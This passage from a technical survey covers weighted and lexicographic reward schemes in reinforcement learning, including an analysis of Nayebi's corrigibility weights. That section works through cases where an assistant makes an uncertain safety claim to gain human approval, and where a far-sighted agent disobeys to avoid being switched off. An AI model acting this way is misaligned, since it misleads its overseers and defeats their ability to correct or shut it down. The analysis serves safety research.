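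Rounding can break ties even when the levels are stored separately. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 exceeds 0.3 by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Two plans that cause 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.3 units of harm should tie, but a program that compares the stored level-1 numbers will let this difference override everything at level 2. With a real weight of 10⁶, the same error would count as less than 10⁻¹⁰ units of output. To preserve ties, a program must use fractions at level 1 or allow a tolerance.

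Benci and colleagues stop their iterative algorithms only when every level has changed by less than a real tolerance. They explain that an infinitesimal threshold would favour negligible improvements at a high level over correcting enormous errors at a low one. Their criterion tests for coefficientwise convergence, which suits their eigenvalue problems but can be misleading in value iteration, as in the example with actions a and b.

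Their work on Markov chains comes closest to MDPs, since a chain is an MDP with a fixed policy. In one five-state chain, one of the states can be entered from only one other state, with probability ε. In the long run, the chain spends an infinitesimal fraction of its time there, 22ε/(127 + 9ε). If the probability of leaving that state is also ε, the fraction becomes 22/(149 − 13ε), or about 0.148, because the two infinitesimals cancel, as ε and δ did in long-run penalties.

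One argument for fixed-length arithmetic is that it scales better than symbolic software, which reportedly struggles with linear systems as small as 8 × 8. *Design and FPGA Synthesis of BAN Processing Unit for Non-Archimedean Number Crunching* (Rossi, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2023) presents a processing unit for bounded algorithmic numbers on a reconfigurable chip, designed with real-time applications in mind. The conference talk *Numerical Non-standard Calculus* (Fiaschi, 2023) lists deep reinforcement learning as an application in which such methods had already been tested, but its abstract gives no results. An older line of work uses Yaroslav Sergeyev's Grossone. *The Mathematical Intelligencer flunks the Olympics* (Gutman, Katz and colleagues, 2016) criticises his claims about an "Infinity computer" and analyses algorithmic problems that any genuine implementation has to face.

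### Weights for ranked temporal-logic objectives

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) uses real weights so that ordinary Q-learning can handle ranked objectives about infinite runs, such as visiting a place infinitely often or never entering a danger zone. For each objective, an automaton follows the run and marks certain transitions as progress. A run meets the objective if it contains infinitely many marked transitions.

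The ranking affects only the final reward. For each objective, a tracker stores one bit that records whether a marked transition has occurred since the last reset. The agent can "cash in" these bits, which resets them. The run then continues without a reward with probability ζ. With probability 1 − ζ, it ends and gives a reward equal to the sum of the weights of the objectives whose bits were set. If ζ is close to 1, the run will probably last long enough for the final reward to reflect the objectives that the agent can keep meeting.

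Let p be the smallest non-zero difference between the probabilities with which two deterministic stationary strategies meet the same objective. For k objectives, Hahn and colleagues set the last weight f_k to 1 and require

f_i ≥ (1 + 1/p) f_(i+1).

Suppose one strategy is lexicographically better than another and they first differ at objective i. The better strategy gains at least pf_i there and loses at most the sum of all later weights. By the condition, pf_i is at least pf_(i+1) + f_(i+1), and the f_(i+1) term covers the largest possible loss at objective i + 1. Repeating this for the remaining objectives leaves an advantage of at least pf_k = p. This is the sufficient-weight theorem for several levels, with D = 1 because the values are probabilities.

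Hahn and colleagues also explain why they don't compare the estimated probabilities lexicographically. The agent may cash in before its long-run behaviour has settled, which can inflate an estimate by up to (1 − ζ)E, where E is the largest expected number of cash-in transitions before the run settles. In a lexicographic comparison, any such error in the first objective would outweigh real differences in the others. With weights, the best strategy still ranks first if the error times the sum of the weights is less than p.

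The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't calculate p. In the experiments, the default ratio between successive weights was 10, which satisfies the condition only if p is at least 1/9. With three objectives, the weights are 100, 10 and 1, which add up to 111. At p = 1/9 and the default ζ = 0.99, E must then be below about 0.1 to satisfy the error condition. Hahn and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand to reduce training time.

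The method still found the expected strategies in the robot examples. The robot moved on a 4 × 7 grid, covering one or two squares at random with each move. When its first priority was to patrol one of two pairs of squares forever, it did so with probability 1 and avoided danger with probability 0.75. When avoiding danger came first, it always stayed safe but could carry out the patrol with probability only 0.5. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend heavily on well-chosen parameters, but report that the technique was robust in practice.

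### Weights for corrigibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies weights to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. In each round, the assistant can act without approval, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. It maximises a sum of five terms:

1. deference, which is 1 for waiting and −1 for the other two choices
2. preserving access to the off switch
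3. truthfulness, which is 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. usefulness at the task, which lies between −B and B.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a real weighted sum with weights w₁ > w₂ > w₃ > w₄ > w₅ > 0. For one round, the conditions are

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + Bw₅
w₃ > w₄/2 + Bw₅
w₄ > 2Bw₅/c,

where c plays the part of the smallest non-zero penalty for an irreversible effect. The third condition says that the smallest loss at level 4 must outweigh the largest gain at level 5. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three.

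The weights can be this small because a lie lowers truthfulness by 2 units. A message that is only probably true lowers it by less in expectation. Suppose the human approves an action only if the assistant calls it safe, and the assistant is 99 percent sure that it is. Calling it safe has an expected weighted loss of 0.02 · 22 = 0.44. If approval raises expected usefulness by 0.6 and changes nothing else, the assistant makes the claim. A strictly lexicographic assistant would stay silent. Nayebi's theorem that all messages of an optimal assistant are true therefore requires the assistant to be certain of what it says.

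For several rounds, Nayebi assumes a finite horizon T and a discount factor γ below 1. The margins in the three conditions, written as

Δ₁ = 2w₁ − 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
Δ₂ = 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
Δ₃ = cw₄ − 2Bw₅,

must each exceed m = 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅ is an upper bound on the absolute value of the reward in a round. This ensures that nothing in later rounds can make up for a violation now.

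The requirement limits γ severely. Since c is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than w₄, so w₄ must exceed m, and so must the larger weights w₂ and w₃. The condition on Δ₁ then gives w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + m/2 > 2m. Adding these up, S > 5m = 10Sγ/(1 − γ), so

γ < 1/11.

All later rounds together then count less than a tenth as much as the current one. The limit of 1/11 holds for every choice of weights, because larger gaps between the weights also increase S. Enlarging the gaps as γ approaches 1, which Nayebi suggests for future work, would therefore not raise the limit. A guarantee for far-sighted agents would need a different condition.

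The bound on the probability of a violation also weakens quickly as the horizon T grows. If the learned utilities or the planner are slightly wrong, the bound contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1). For γ = 1/11 and ten rounds, this factor is about 2.6 billion, because errors in late rounds barely affect the discounted total that the assistant maximises.

Infinitesimal weights would still require a condition of this kind. Suppose that shutdown ends all further rewards for deference, and that the human would switch the assistant off now but would approve all its later requests. Waiting now earns 1. Acting without approval to avoid shutdown earns −1 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of −1 + γ/(1 − γ) over a long horizon. If γ is above 2/3, disobeying once gives a higher discounted total for deference. A lexicographic agent would also disobey, because it prioritizes this total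 rather than deference in each round.

### The case for each representation

| | Real weight | Separate levels | Truncated series in ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact priority | If W exceeds the threshold for the model | In every environment | If infinitesimals appear only in rewards, or if enough terms are kept and the horizon is not too long |
| Level-1 error of size e | Counts as We units of level 2 | Overrides level 2 unless there is a tolerance | Overrides level 2 unless there is a tolerance |
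| Computation | Any standard solver | One ordinary problem per level | Special arithmetic |

A real weight is the easiest to use and works well when the model is known and its gaps are large. If the gaps are unknown, a moderate weight limits the loss. With D = 100 and W = 10⁴, the agent loses at most 0.01 at level 1, and a level-1 error of 10⁻⁶ counts as only 0.01 units of level 2. This suits a designer who accepts the approximate optimality that Skalse and colleagues define, which lets a policy fall short by a permitted amount at each level.

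Separate levels are better when priority must be exact in environments the designer hasn't seen. They can also tolerate more error if the gap is known. Suppose again that g = 10⁻⁴ and D = 100, and that two actions tie at level 1 but differ by 1 at level 2. An agent that compares levels and treats level-1 values within g/2 of each other as tied chooses correctly if its level-1 errors are below g/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the agent instead gives level 1 a weight of 10⁶ and adds the levels, two opposite level-1 errors of size e change the comparison by 2 · 10⁶ · e, so e must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷, fifty times smaller.

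Series in ε are worth the extra computation when the discount factor or the probabilities contain infinitesimals, because the solution then requires division, which is not defined for vectors.
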